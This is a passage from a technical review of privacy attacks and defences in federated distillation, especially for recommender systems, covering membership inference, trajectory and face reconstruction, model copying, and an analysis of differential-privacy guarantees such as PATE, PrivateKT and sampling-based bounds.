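2. For each place in those regions, it collects five anonymous sequences of visits that include the place. If there aren't enough, it makes some up from sequences of categories, with no more than 5 km between stops.
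3. It runs the shadow model on these sequences and averages the resulting features.
4. A small neural network decides from the average whether the user has been to the place. The attacker trains this network on a public model, for which it knows which sequences were in the training data.

The attacker doesn't have the user's real history, so it uses the anonymous sequences instead. They work because people who visit the same place often have other places in common. The first step is harder to explain for MAC, because the shadow model trains on reference sequences that cover every place in the data.

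Long and colleagues compared this attack with two simpler ones on check-ins from New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. They also attacked DCLR, a similar system in which phones share model parameters. The F1 scores were:

| Attack | DCLR (parameters), Foursquare | DCLR, Weeplace | MAC (predictions), Foursquare | MAC, Weeplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
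| Comparison of item embeddings | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Trajectory inference | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Random guessing scored 0.04 on Foursquare and 0.08 on Weeplace. The second attack in the table adapts the shadow-model attack on shared item embeddings. It did worse than trajectory inference because it uses only changes to the place in question, without the information available from related places.

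Switching from parameters to predictions helped modestly, reducing the strongest attack's F1 by 13% on Foursquare and 15% on Weeplace. If the attacker named as many places as the user had visited, a little over half of the guesses would be right. However, the attacker needs a lot of background data. Long and colleagues gave the attacker 15% of all the check-in sequences, chosen to cover every place. They consider this realistic because services such as Foursquare and Weeplace have released anonymised records.

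Distillation has a second advantage in these results, which is that noise protects users better. Long and colleagues added Gaussian noise of scale λ to each phone's model before it shared anything. Each cell gives the attack's F1 and then the hit ratio for the top ten places:

| System and data | No noise | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLR, Foursquare | 0.61 / 0.43 | 0.60 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.20 / 0.24 |
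| DCLR, Weeplace | 0.64 / 0.47 | 0.62 / 0.45 | 0.47 / 0.42 | 0.38 / 0.36 |
| MAC, Foursquare | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.42 | 0.19 / 0.32 |
| MAC, Weeplace | 0.54 / 0.48 | 0.48 / 0.46 | 0.32 / 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.39 |

Long and colleagues conclude that noise is ineffective unless it makes the recommender impractical, but their results for MAC are more encouraging. On Foursquare, noise of scale 0.01 cut the attack's F1 from 0.53 to 0.30 and reduced MAC's hit ratio by only 3%. The same noise reduced DCLR's hit ratio by about a third. On Weeplace, the two systems lost about the same accuracy, 9% to 10%, but the attack was weaker against MAC afterwards.

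### Hiding a few sensitive places

Noise applies equally to every place, but most users care more about hiding a clinic than a supermarket. The simplest way to hide a few places is to reset their embeddings to the starting values before sharing anything. But this leaves traces of them in the embeddings of other places on the same journeys and makes the recommendations worse.

Long and colleagues instead had each phone run the attack on itself during training. The phone minimises the ordinary recommendation loss plus 0.6 times a second term. For each sensitive place p, that term measures

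|A(p) − average of A over five unrelated places|,

where A is the attack network's estimate of the probability that the user has visited a place. The aim is for a sensitive place to look like any place the user has no connection with. If the phone simply pushed the estimate as low as possible, the place might stand out for the opposite reason. The attack network keeps learning too, so the phone has to hide the places from an increasingly capable opponent.

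The researchers picked the sensitive places at random and favoured rarely visited ones, on the assumption that people are keener to hide those. For MAC on Foursquare, the attack's F1 on the hidden places and the hit ratio were:

| Hidden places | Reset embeddings | Train against the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 / 0.42 | 0.14 / 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.35 / 0.38 | 0.15 / 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.28 / 0.35 | 0.15 / 0.42 |
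| 20 | 0.16 / 0.27 | 0.16 / 0.35 |

Training against the attack hid up to ten places while barely affecting the recommendations. With 20 hidden places, the hit ratio fell by 18% on Foursquare and 15% on Weeplace. The defence works for predictions as well as parameters because it removes the information from the model before the phone uses the model to make predictions.

The phones' defence was trained against the same kind of attack that the researchers used to test it, so a different attack might find information that this one misses. The defence also protects only the places a user thinks to list, so someone who lists a clinic but not the pharmacy next door may still reveal the clinic visit.

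## What have attacks on federated distillation recovered in other tasks?

Researchers have mostly tested attacks on federated distillation against image classifiers, not recommenders. Attackers have used logits to estimate the mix of labels in a client's data, identify individual training records, reconstruct faces and copy whole models. They have done this even though logits are usually thought to contain far less sensitive information than model parameters (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2024, *Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*).

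### The mix of labels

In *Unveiling Client Privacy Leakage from Public Dataset Usage in Federated Distillation*, Shi, Ouyang and Wang (2025) attacked FedMD, DS-FL and Cronus, three methods in which clients make predictions on a shared reference dataset. For their main tests, they divided CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, among ten clients.

An imperfect model tends to make mistakes in favour of the labels it saw most often. Shi and colleagues trained one model mostly on cats and trucks and then showed it horses. On average it gave "horse" a probability of 0.57, "cat" 0.22 and "truck" 0.07. A server can use this tendency to estimate a client's label mix. It picks reference photos with equal numbers of each label and averages the client's predictions,

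p̂ = (1/n) Σ softmax(z(x)),

where z(x) is the client's logits for photo x and n is the number of photos. Shi and colleagues averaged the result over ten rounds. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the estimated and true mixes, which is 0 for a perfect estimate:

| Clients' label mixes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly even | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.42 |
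| Moderately uneven | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
| Very uneven | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because an attacker with no information would do better to assume all ten labels are equally common. A rough calculation suggests that this assumption would score about 0.05 in the nearly even case, so the attack gained little. In the moderately uneven case it would score about 0.5, so the 0.10 for DS-FL is good evidence of a leak.

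The attack works only if the client's model is fairly inaccurate. A perfect classifier would give each label to a tenth of the balanced photos, and the average would reveal nothing. In the moderately uneven case, clients that trained alone classified only 46% of photos correctly.

Shi and colleagues still found the leak when they took the reference photos from CIFAR-100, which has different categories. For DS-FL in the moderately uneven case, the divergence was 0.10, compared with 0.59 for random guesses.

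### Individual training records

Membership inference tests whether a record the attacker already has, such as a photo, was in a client's training data. In the attacks by Shi and colleagues, the server slips the record into the reference dataset, and the client returns a prediction for it along with the others.

Models are usually more confident about examples they trained on, but some photos are easy for any model. The server therefore compares the client's confidence with that of reference models that didn't train on the photo. This is a version of the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2022. If a model gives the correct label a probability p, its score is

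φ = log(p / (1 − p)).

The server fits a normal distribution to the reference models' scores and calculates the probability that a random score from it would be lower than the client's. Suppose the reference scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A client that gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 has a score of 2.94, nearly four standard deviations above the mean, so the photo was very probably in its training data. A client that gives the correct label a probability of 0.75 has a score of 1.10, which is typical of the reference models.

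The server can't easily train suitable reference models, because it doesn't know what the client's data look like. Shi and colleagues found two ways around this:

- Co-op LiRA uses the other clients as reference models. The server estimates every client's label mix and keeps the clients whose mix is close to the target's.
- Distillation-based LiRA trains 32 student models to imitate the target client on random parts of the reference dataset, leaving out the photo in question. The students behave much like the client's model but have never seen the photo.

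They measured the true-positive rate, the share of training records that the attack finds, at a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that it wrongly flags 1% of other records. Guessing would find 1%. The results for distillation-based LiRA were:

| Private data | Label mixes | FedMD | DS-FL | Cronus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | nearly even | 20.9% | 35.8% | 32.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | very uneven | 9.7% | 12.9% | 7.2% |
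| CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as reference | nearly even | 11.2% | 34.6% | 28.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing photos) | nearly even | 3.1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Purchase (shoppers' records) | nearly even | 1.9% | 5.9% | 2.4% |

Co-op LiRA identified 20% to 22% of the training photos on CIFAR-10 when the labels were nearly evenly distributed. Both attacks were much weaker on clothing photos and shoppers' records. Of these datasets, the shoppers' records are the most similar to a recommender's data, so the CIFAR-10 figures alone would overstate the evidence of a risk to recommenders.

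Clients could refuse to make predictions for photos in their own training data. Shi and colleagues tried two ways around this defence. Distilling a copy of the client's model from its other predictions and querying the copy still found 4.5% of the training photos. Sending the client slightly altered versions of the photo found 4.2%.

Adding noise during training worked better but reduced accuracy. The weakest noise tested on DS-FL cut the share of training photos that Co-op LiRA found from 15.8% to 2.9%, and the clients' accuracy from 59% to 49%.

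Shi and colleagues call the server honest-but-curious because these systems allow it to choose the reference examples. But that choice gives it more power than a server that only studies what it receives, since it can pick examples to expose a particular record.

Earlier attacks made different assumptions. The 2024 survey *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* lists FD-Leaks as an attack designed for federated distillation. According to Shi and colleagues, the attacker in FD-Leaks is another client, which uses its own model as the shadow model. FD-Leaks reached a balanced accuracy of up to 75% on CIFAR-100, compared with 50% for guessing. A client or a server can run GradDiff, but it needs substitute data that resemble the victim's. GradDiff reached accuracies of 67% and 79% against two other distillation systems.

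For comparison, Shi and colleagues cite attacks on shared parameters that reached 76.3% on CIFAR-100 when the attacker was a client and 92.1% when it was the server. The set-ups differed, but distillation seems to protect only slightly better than parameter sharing against another client.

### Faces

Takahashi, Liu and Liu (2023), in *Breaching FedMD*, reconstructed faces from the predictions of face-recognition models. Their Paired-Logits Inversion attack needs closely related reference data. The server must have clear photos of other people and less sensitive photos of the targets, such as pictures in which they are younger, blurred or wearing masks. It then works as follows:

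1. The server trains its own model on the reference photos.
2. For each clear reference photo, it pairs its own model's prediction with the client's.
3. It trains an inversion network to turn each pair of predictions back into the photo.
4. It works out what pair of predictions a private photo of the target should produce. The client should be certain who it is, because it trained on such photos. The server's model should be much less sure.
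5. It feeds this pair to the inversion network, which produces a face.

Takahashi and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the face was more like the average of the target's private photos than the average of anyone else's private photos or of any public photos. They attacked FedMD, DS-FL and FedGEMS, a related system with a larger model on the server. They also ran gradient inversion against ordinary federated learning. The success rates with ten clients were:

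| Face collection | Gradients | FedMD | DS-FL | FedGEMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, blurred reference photos | 95% | 70% | 49% | 17% |
| LAG, younger reference photos | 99% | 66% | 15% | 39% |
| LFW, masked reference photos | 86% | 77% | 18% | 65% |

Distillation gave some protection in every case, but FedMD still leaked recognisable faces for at least about two-thirds of the targets. DS-FL leaked less than FedMD on all three collections, probably in part because its reference photos have no labels.

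These figures are for a version of the attack without a prior, which is a rough guess at the target's appearance. A server with labelled reference photos can make this guess by using an image model to remove the mask, sharpen the picture or make the person look older. Giving the guess enough weight raised the success rate on LFW to 100% for FedMD and FedGEMS. However, the guesses were more like the private photos than the final reconstructions were (0.92 against 0.77 for FedMD, where 1 is identical). The server could have made the guesses without the client's predictions, so the 100% is not a good measure of what the predictions reveal.

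The attack produces a typical face for each person and doesn't recover any particular photo. That is still a serious leak in face recognition, because the typical face identifies the person.

### The model itself

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) copied clients' models with an attack called AdaMSA, described in *Quantifying and Defending against the Privacy Risk in Logit-based Federated Learning*. In this attack, the server has only the reference examples and the logits that the client sent in each round. It doesn't choose the reference data or know the design of the client's model.

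The server trains its own model to match a weighted average of the client's recent logits,

p̂ = Σ (t / Z) p^t,

where p^t is the client's logits in round t, the sum covers the current round and the three before it, and Z makes the weights add up to 1. Later rounds count slightly more. Averaging smooths out differences between rounds and made the copy up to 4 percentage points more accurate than simpler attacks.

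The tests used handwritten digits (EMNIST) and house numbers from street photos (SVHN). The table gives the accuracy of the client's model and of the copy on the client's kind of data:

| Private data | Reference data | Client's model | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | the same collection | 83.4% | 83.8% |
| Handwritten digits | another set of digits | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| House numbers | the same collection | 71.1% | 71.3% |
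| House numbers | animals and vehicles | 53.6% | 53.8% |
| House numbers | assorted objects (TinyImageNet) | 51.1% | 53.5% |

Even with unrelated reference data, the server's copy of the client's model recognized house numbers as accurately as the original. The unrelated data made both models less accurate, so the server stole a worse model only because the client's own model was worse.

Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the two models give the same answers to the same photos, and a model that reads digits accurately reveals little about whose digits it was trained on. Wan and colleagues worry more that a server could use the copied model to run further attacks that need access to the model.

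The FedLP defence adds noise to the logit for only one label. The client tries each label in turn and picks the one where noise would most disrupt the training of a copy. In the test with handwritten digits, FedLP reduced the client's accuracy by about 8 percentage points less than ordinary noise did for the same level of protection.

The protection looks weaker for house numbers. When FedLP was used with reference examples from a separate domain, animals and vehicles, the copy's accuracy was about 61%. The client's own model fell from 71% without the defence to about 59% with it, so the copy was still at least as good as the original. FedLP also adds the same random amount to the chosen label for every reference example in a round. An attacker who knew this could try to estimate the amount and subtract it, which AdaMSA doesn't do.

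### Records that distillation protects least

In federated distillation, a client's model acts as the teacher. In *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tested whether a student model carries information about its teacher's training data even though the student was not trained on that data. They used ordinary distillation with one teacher and one student.

On average, distillation made membership inference less accurate, but it protected some records very little. For 5% of the teacher's records, the attack's accuracy fell by less than 8 percentage points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on a set of shopping records and less than 4 on a set of hospital records.

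A teacher's predictions for other examples can reveal whether a record was in its training data. Jagielski and colleagues could tell with 73% accuracy whether a teacher had been trained on a photo of a red parrot by looking only at its predictions for ten other photos. Only two of these showed birds. Most of the others had similar red colours, and training on the parrot photo had made the teacher slightly more likely to classify them as birds.

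A server in federated distillation receives this kind of answer. It would still need to work out which answers leak information, and Jagielski and colleagues trained 4,000 shadow models to do that. They found more leakage when the student's examples included near-duplicates of the teacher's.

Distillation-based LiRA works because students lose much of the information about individual training records. This is compatible with the finding by Jagielski and colleagues that students inherit the teacher's behaviour on some records, because the loss is uneven. Shi and colleagues identify other records, on which the client and its students behave differently.

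An average over all records can hide the ones with the least protection. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) illustrates this with an absurd defence that reveals whether one chosen person's record was in the training data and nothing about anyone else. It would pass a standard test on a large dataset while giving that person no privacy.

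Real models have a milder form of the same problem. An attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 model identified 4% of training photos overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but it identified the most exposed photo in 99.9% of the training runs that included it. The most exposed photos tended to have wrong labels or show unusual scenes, such as a boat on land.

Aerni and colleagues therefore tested five defences on records that they expected to be especially exposed. Two of the defences use distillation:

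- Data-free knowledge distillation trains the student only on synthetic images. In a standard test it looked like one of the most private of the five defences, but the attack found 72.2% of mislabelled training photos.
- SELENA trains several teachers on different parts of the data. The student learns about each photo only from teachers that didn't train on it. The attack found 13.8% of mislabelled photos, and 52.7% of those that could have a duplicate in the training data. A teacher that hasn't seen the mislabelled photo may have seen its duplicate, or the reverse, so the wrong label can still reach the student.

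Aerni and colleagues also trained a model with clipped gradients and so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless. Heuristic defences of similar accuracy leaked at least 5.5 times as much as this model. The two distillation defences were slightly more accurate than it. Noise also failed to give reasonable protection when they tuned it to reach about 92% accuracy.

The study used one image dataset, and most of its exposed records were artificial. Its results show that a low average score can't rule out such a high risk, but they don't show how many ordinary users face it. *Technical Report for the Forgotten-by-Design Project* (2025) accepts the critique and recommends testing defences on vulnerable records.

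### What carries over to recommenders

Membership inference could do more damage in a recommender than in an image classifier. An attacker on an image classifier needs a photo before testing whether it was in the training data, but a recommender's server already has the full list of possible interactions. The server of a film recommender could test every film in the catalogue for a given user and rebuild that user's viewing history.

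If the best CIFAR-10 result applied to an average MovieLens-100K user, the server would find 36% of the films the user had watched and wrongly name 1% of the rest. That is about 38 of the user's 106 films, along with 16 that the user hadn't watched. No published test shows that a recommender would leak at these rates. Leakage could be higher because a phone has far fewer training examples than the CIFAR-10 clients, which had about 4,000 photos each, so its model may memorise them more. It could also be lower, because users' tastes vary widely and distillation-based LiRA worked less well when clients had very uneven data.

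Both LiRA attacks need a server that can choose which items clients score. PTF-FedRec doesn't allow this, because each client picks items from its own training data. This blocks the attacks as published but gives users little protection. Each client already sends scores for films it trained on, so the server doesn't need to insert any, and the Top Guess Attack finds most of the positives by sorting those scores.

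In MAC, phones send predictions on reference sequences to their neighbours. A server that generates these sequences could insert a suspected journey, but to see the predictions it would also have to pose as a neighbour or work with one. The finding about near-duplicates is a more immediate concern, because MAC's spliced sequences contain parts of real journeys and some closely resemble the records that phones trained on.

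The label-mix attack would fit MAC well because the labels in a place recommender are places. A neighbour might learn which places a phone's owner visits most by averaging the phone's predictions over many reference sequences. Estimates for single places would be rough because there are thousands of places, but totals for categories such as clinics or places of worship could be more reliable. Long and colleagues didn't report testing this simple method. The server in PTF-FedRec doesn't need it because it already trains a model of each user's taste.

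Paired-Logits Inversion is less useful against a recommender because it recovers what a typical example of a label looks like, and a recommender's labels are usually items whose descriptions are public.

Of these attacks, model copying applies most directly to recommender systems. A copy of the recommender on someone's phone can predict what that person likes or where they go, whereas a copied digit classifier reveals little about any one person. The trajectory attack on MAC already starts by distilling such a copy. AdaMSA suggests that an attacker could improve the copy by combining predictions from several rounds, and that using unrelated reference sequences might not prevent the copying.

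The tests of PTF-FedRec and MAC also have the weakness that Aerni and colleagues describe, because their F1 scores summarise results across many users and items. These scores can't measure how safe the most exposed interaction is, such as a single visit to a clinic by someone who otherwise goes only to shops and cafés. Researchers could measure this by adding one out-of-character item to each simulated user's history and counting how often an attacker finds it with very few false positives.

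## When does distillation come with a provable privacy guarantee?

Distillation changes what a client sends, whereas differential privacy limits how much anything the client sends can depend on private data. A system can have either one without the other, but designers of federated distillation often rely on distillation as if it provided differential privacy.

*Trustworthy Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning* (Freire, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) is a systematic review of 51 studies of federated distillation with shared reference data. About 30 of these studies base their privacy claims only on the fact that raw data stay on the client and only predictions or synthetic examples leave it. Freire and colleagues call this argument "valid but quantitatively weak". Attackers get less information, but the argument does not quantify how much they can still learn, and the attacks by Shi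 and colleagues on FedMD and similar systems show that they can learn something.

The review counts four studies that combine distillation with differential privacy. Two detect intrusions in industrial networks and one trains on graphs. The fourth is FedDyn, the only recommender among the 51, which hides real items among fake IDs. According to the review, FedDyn has no bounded privacy budget, so it has no formal guarantee. The stated values of ε across the four studies range from 0.5 to 10, without consistent figures for δ or for the total over many rounds. Adding noise can reduce performance only slightly. In one intrusion detector, it lowered precision from 98.65% to 97.94%.

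Any useful privacy guarantee needs randomness. A trained model always gives the same score for the same input, so if one extra film in a user's history moves a score from 0.80 to 0.81, an observer who knows everything else can tell the two histories apart with certainty. Designs differ in where they add randomness and in whether they protect one interaction or all of a user's interactions.

### Noisy votes among teachers

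The best-known guarantee for distillation belongs to Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), a method from Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*. PATE splits the private data into separate parts and trains one teacher model on each. The teachers vote on labels for public examples, and a student learns from the winning labels. The label for example x is

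f(x) = argmax_j {n_j(x) + Lap(1/γ)},

where n_j(x) is the number of teachers that chose label j, and Lap(1/γ) is random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/γ.

If each person's data go to only one teacher, changing those data can change only one vote. One count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, which makes each answer (2γ, 0)-differentially private. Over T answers, the total is

ε = 4Tγ² + 2γ√(2T ln(1/δ)).

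With γ = 0.05, 100 answers and δ = 0.00001, ε is 5.8. A closer analysis lowered ε to 2.04 by accounting for how strongly the teachers agreed. If 200 of 250 teachers choose the same label, noise of scale 20 will almost never change the winning label, and neither will one person's data.

Papernot, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE*, switched to Gaussian noise and let the teachers decline to answer when they disagreed. A question that splits the teachers costs the most privacy and also produces the least reliable label, so skipping it helps on both counts. The results were:

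| Task | Answers used | ε | Student's accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 286 | 1.97 | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| House numbers | 3,098 | 4.96 | 91.6% | 92.8% |
| Census records | 524 | 1.90 | 83.7% | 85.0% |
| 150 printed symbols | 10,762 | 2.03 | 75.5% | 82.2% |

These values of ε depend on the votes, which are private, so publishing the values safely requires extra noise. This noise raises the estimate by less than half.

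Both PATE papers define their guarantee for one training example. But the proof only requires that at most one teacher's vote changes, so the guarantee also covers all the data that teacher learned from. When each user's data goes to a single teacher, as *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) describes, PATE protects all of a user's data.

PATE would be difficult to apply to phones. Each teacher needs enough data to be a good model. In the symbol task, every teacher had about 13,000 images, while the recommender datasets average between 8 and 106 interactions per user. The teachers also have to vote on the same prediction. If the prediction is whether a particular user will like a film, only that user's phone has the data to make it well. If it is the next item in a sequence, there are thousands of possible answers, so the votes would often be split.

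In PATE, the operator who counts the teacher models' votes sees them before adding the noise. PATE therefore protects people from anyone who studies the student model, but not from the operator. In a federated recommender, the operator is usually the party users need protection from.

### Noise on every prediction

A client that doesn't trust the server can add noise to its own predictions. Suppose it scores 100 items between 0 and 1 in each of 20 rounds, with a total user-level ε of 8. An ε of 8 is already a weak guarantee, because an observer who was 50% sure of something about the user could become 99.97% sure.

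The client sends 2,000 scores altogether. Under simple composition it divides the budget equally, which leaves ε = 8/2,000 = 0.004 for each score. A different history could move a score all the way from 0 to 1, so the Laplace noise needs a scale of

1 / 0.004 = 250.

Gaussian noise with tighter accounting does better. Two histories can produce lists of scores that differ by 1 in every entry, so the greatest distance between the lists is Δ = √2,000, or about 44.7. With the accounting rules that Papernot and colleagues used for Gaussian votes, noise with a standard deviation of σ gives

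ε = Δ² / (2σ²) + (Δ/σ) √(2 ln(1/δ)).

For δ = 0.00001, σ = 30.9 makes the first term 1.05 and the second 6.95, for a total of 8. An exact calculation for Gaussian noise lowers σ to about 26.8. In either case, the noise is around 30 times as large as the range of the scores.

This noise protects all of a user's data, and protecting only a single interaction would require just as much noise. Without limits on how the client trains, one extra film could move a score from 0 to 1, so the worst-case change is the same in both cases.

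The calculation also assumes that the choice of items doesn't depend on the user's history. PTF-FedRec doesn't meet this assumption, because its clients upload scores for items they trained on, so the list of items itself reveals information about that history. A client could avoid the problem by scoring the whole catalogue every time, but for the 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K the Laplace scale would rise from 250 to 4,205.

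Sun and Lyu (2020) met the same obstacle with image classifiers in *Federated Model Distillation with Noise-Free Differential Privacy*. Their clients made 100,000 predictions over 20 rounds, and their strict target privacy budgets required noise with a standard deviation between 10,000 and 10 million. Sun and Lyu left the accuracy out of their results because it was close to random guessing.

The only direct measurement on a recommender comes from Yuan and colleagues, who found that Laplace noise reduced PTF-FedRec's ranking quality by 11% to 21%. They give no ε, but their attack results allow a rough estimate. On Steam-200K, the attacker still identified 84% of the positives. Noise with a scale of 0.27 would have caused that many errors even if every positive had scored exactly 1 and every negative 0, and a narrower gap between the scores would have required less noise. An average Steam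 user trains on about 125 items, so one full upload would have a whole-user ε of more than 400. The noise therefore gave almost no formal protection, and a small enough ε to be meaningful would reduce ranking quality much further.

### Adding up before adding noise

Adding noise to the sum of many users' scores distorts the result much less than adding it to each upload. One user can change each summed score by at most 1, no matter how many others contribute, so the sum needs only as much noise as a single upload (σ = 30.9 in the example). Dividing the sum by the number of users then shrinks the noise by the same factor. If each phone adds noise to its own upload instead, the noise accumulates in the sum, and averaging over more users reduces it more slowly.

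| Users | Noise in the average score, each phone adding its own | Noise in the average score, added once to the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.1 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 0.31 | 0.0031 |

With 1,000 users, noise added once would hardly disturb a score between 0 and 1, while noise added on each phone would swamp it.

Someone has to sum the scores without exposing the individual ones. Users can trust the server or protected hardware to do this and add the noise. Alternatively, the phones can use secure aggregation, with each adding a small share of the noise. For 1,000 users, each phone would add noise of 0.98 to every score, and the shares would combine to give 30.9.

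This arrangement depends on the other users adding their share of the noise. If the other 999 phones were fake accounts that added no noise and gave their own scores to the server, the operator could subtract those scores and leave the real user with noise of only 0.98. That user's ε would be about 1,270 instead of 8.

Like ordinary secure aggregation, this method suits FedMD but not PTF-FedRec, whose server has to match scores to users. MAC, the place recommender, averages predictions over a phone's chosen neighbours, so its groups could be too small for this method. With 50 neighbours, the noise in an average score would be 0.62.

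Whatever noise is used, a strong whole-user guarantee against the server means that the server would receive nearly the same messages from a user whose tastes were completely different. The server therefore can't learn a user's tastes from the messages, so the part of the model that personalizes recommendations has to stay on the phone.

### Random answers to a few questions

The noise in the example is so large because the client answers 2,000 questions. PrivateKT, a system by Qi, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially private knowledge transfer for federated learning*, asks only a few. In each round, the server picks K public examples, sometimes as few as two, and favours those about which its own model is least certain. Each client predicts one label per example and then randomises it. It keeps the prediction with probability β and otherwise sends a label chosen at random from all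 C possible labels. The round satisfies ε-local differential privacy if

β = (e^(ε/K) − 1) / (e^(ε/K) − 1 + C).

With ε = 5, two examples and ten labels, β is 0.53, so about half of the answers are real. With 100 examples, β would fall to 0.005.

The server can correct for the random answers because it knows how common they are. It takes the share of clients that reported a label, subtracts (1 − β)/C and divides by β. Suppose 70% of clients really predict a 7 for a handwritten digit. With β = 0.53, about 42% of the reports will be for 7, and the correction turns that back into 70%. The estimate gets more precise as more clients answer.

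Qi and colleagues tested PrivateKT on digits, medical abstracts and chest X-rays. At ε = 5, its best result was within about 1% of centralised training, while ordinary parameter averaging at the same ε lost about 87 percentage points of accuracy on the digits. PrivateKT still reached about 94% on the digits at ε = 2. To make up for having few answers, the server stores those from earlier rounds and trains on its own confident predictions.

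The guarantee covers a client's entire dataset, since the formula holds even if a different dataset would change every prediction, but it applies to only one round. If a client took part in 20 rounds at ε = 5, simple composition would give a total ε of 100. Shuffling the messages, so that the server can't tell who sent which, can reduce the privacy loss in each round, but the losses still add up across rounds, contrary to what Qi and colleagues say. Users also have to trust that the shuffler doesn't work with the server.

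Qi and colleagues did not test a recommender, and they name personalised e-commerce as a setting where suitable public data may not exist. A large number of labels would be another obstacle. If the question were which of 1,682 films a person will watch next, β would be 0.007 at ε = 5 with two questions, so a phone would send its real answer less than 1% of the time. Yes-or-no questions would raise β to 0.85, but a phone could answer only a few of them before using up its privacy budget.

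### Hard labels

PrivateKT sends a single label for each example, known as a hard label, instead of a full set of probabilities. Hard labels reveal less even without randomisation, because one label out of ten carries at most 3.3 bits of information and leaves out the client's confidence, which the membership attacks of Shi and colleagues depend on.

Using hard labels instead of logits need not reduce accuracy. In Sun and Lyu's test with ten clients, hard labels gave 81.6% accuracy on handwritten letters, against 80.7% for logits, and 75.1% on small photos, against 74.6%.

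Hard labels alone don't give a guarantee, however. If a model is nearly undecided between two labels, one training record can change which one it outputs. The probability of the first label then goes from 1 to 0, and no finite ε allows such a change unless δ is 1. Voting without noise has the same weakness. Papernot and colleagues point out that a single teacher can decide the result when two labels are tied or one vote apart.

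Hard labels could weaken privacy in PTF-FedRec. The uploaded scores are already close to the training labels, so a client that rounded them would often send the training labels themselves.

### Sampling instead of noise

Sun and Lyu looked for a guarantee that adds no noise to predictions. In their system, each client draws a random sample of its records before training, uses only that sample and keeps it for every round. They proved that drawing k of n records without replacement is (ε, δ)-differentially private with

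ε = ln((n + 1) / (n + 1 − k)) and δ = k/n.

If a particular record is in the sample, the result could not have come from a dataset without that record. This happens with probability k/n, and the proof counts all of that probability as δ. If the record is not in the sample, the only evidence of whether the dataset contains it is that any given sample is slightly more likely to be drawn from n records than from n + 1. ε is the logarithm of the ratio of those two probabilities, (n + 1)/(n + 1 − k).

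Here δ is the chance that the client uses a record with no protection. Engineers normally choose a tiny δ, such as one in 100,000. With sampling, δ is at least 1/n. For an average Amazon user with eight purchases, it would be at least 12.5% even if the client trained on only one of them. Sun and Lyu acknowledge that their method requires each client to have plenty of data.

They recommend drawing with replacement, which changes the formulas to ε = k ln((n + 1)/n) and δ = 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^k. On handwritten letters, with 2,880 records per client, the results were:

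| Draws | ε | δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 88.1% |
| 300 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 93.6% |
| 2,880 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 96.6% |

The ε values in this table follow from the theorem, which uses natural logarithms. The published values are 2.3 times smaller, as they would be if calculated with base-10 logarithms. This difference matters less than the values of δ. In the last row, ε looks reasonable, but the client trains on 63% of its records with nothing to hide them.

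The theorem's one real advantage is that the privacy loss doesn't grow with the number of predictions. The client samples once, and the guarantee also covers anything it later computes from that sample, which counts as post-processing. But the guarantee protects only a single record, not a user's whole history, because someone with an entirely different history could never have produced the same sample.

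### Does the theorem cover PTF-FedRec?

Yuan and colleagues cite this theorem as the basis for PTF-FedRec's protection of user data. They argue that uploading a random sample of scores satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, and that swapping some of the scores afterwards counts as post-processing. They don't give values for ε or δ.

Suppose the theorem did apply to a user with 100 positives, and the client uploaded 55 of them, the average share in PTF-FedRec. Then

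ε = ln(101/46) = 0.79 and δ = 55/100 = 0.55.

A guarantee that can fail more than half the time for any given film does not protect that film reliably. It also covers only one round, because PTF-FedRec draws a new sample every round. The chance that a film has appeared in at least one upload is 80% after two rounds and 98% after five. After 20 rounds, the chance that it has never appeared is about one in nine million.

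The client mixes its positives with negatives, so an item's presence in an upload doesn't by itself identify it as a positive. This mixing may provide some protection, but the theorem doesn't measure it, and the Top Guess Attack shows that an attacker can easily use the scores to tell the positives from the negatives.

The theorem doesn't apply to PTF-FedRec, because its clients train on their whole history and then choose which scores to upload, whereas Sun and Lyu's clients sample first and train only on that sample. A film that a PTF-FedRec client leaves out of the upload has still shaped the model, so it can affect the scores of the films that the client does upload. Jagielski and colleagues found this kind of indirect leakage when they used a model's predictions for other photos to detect that it had been trained on a photo of a parrot.

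Swapping counts as post-processing only if it can be done using only the result the client has already protected. If that result is a list of items and scores, swapping does not qualify, because the client chooses which scores to swap by checking its private labels again to see which items are positives.

A more generous reading follows Sun and Lyu's theorem, which treats the sampled records themselves, including their labels, as the result. Someone who had only those records would know which items were positives and could choose the swaps, but would still lack the scores, which come from a model trained on the full history. The upload as a whole therefore isn't post-processing on either reading.

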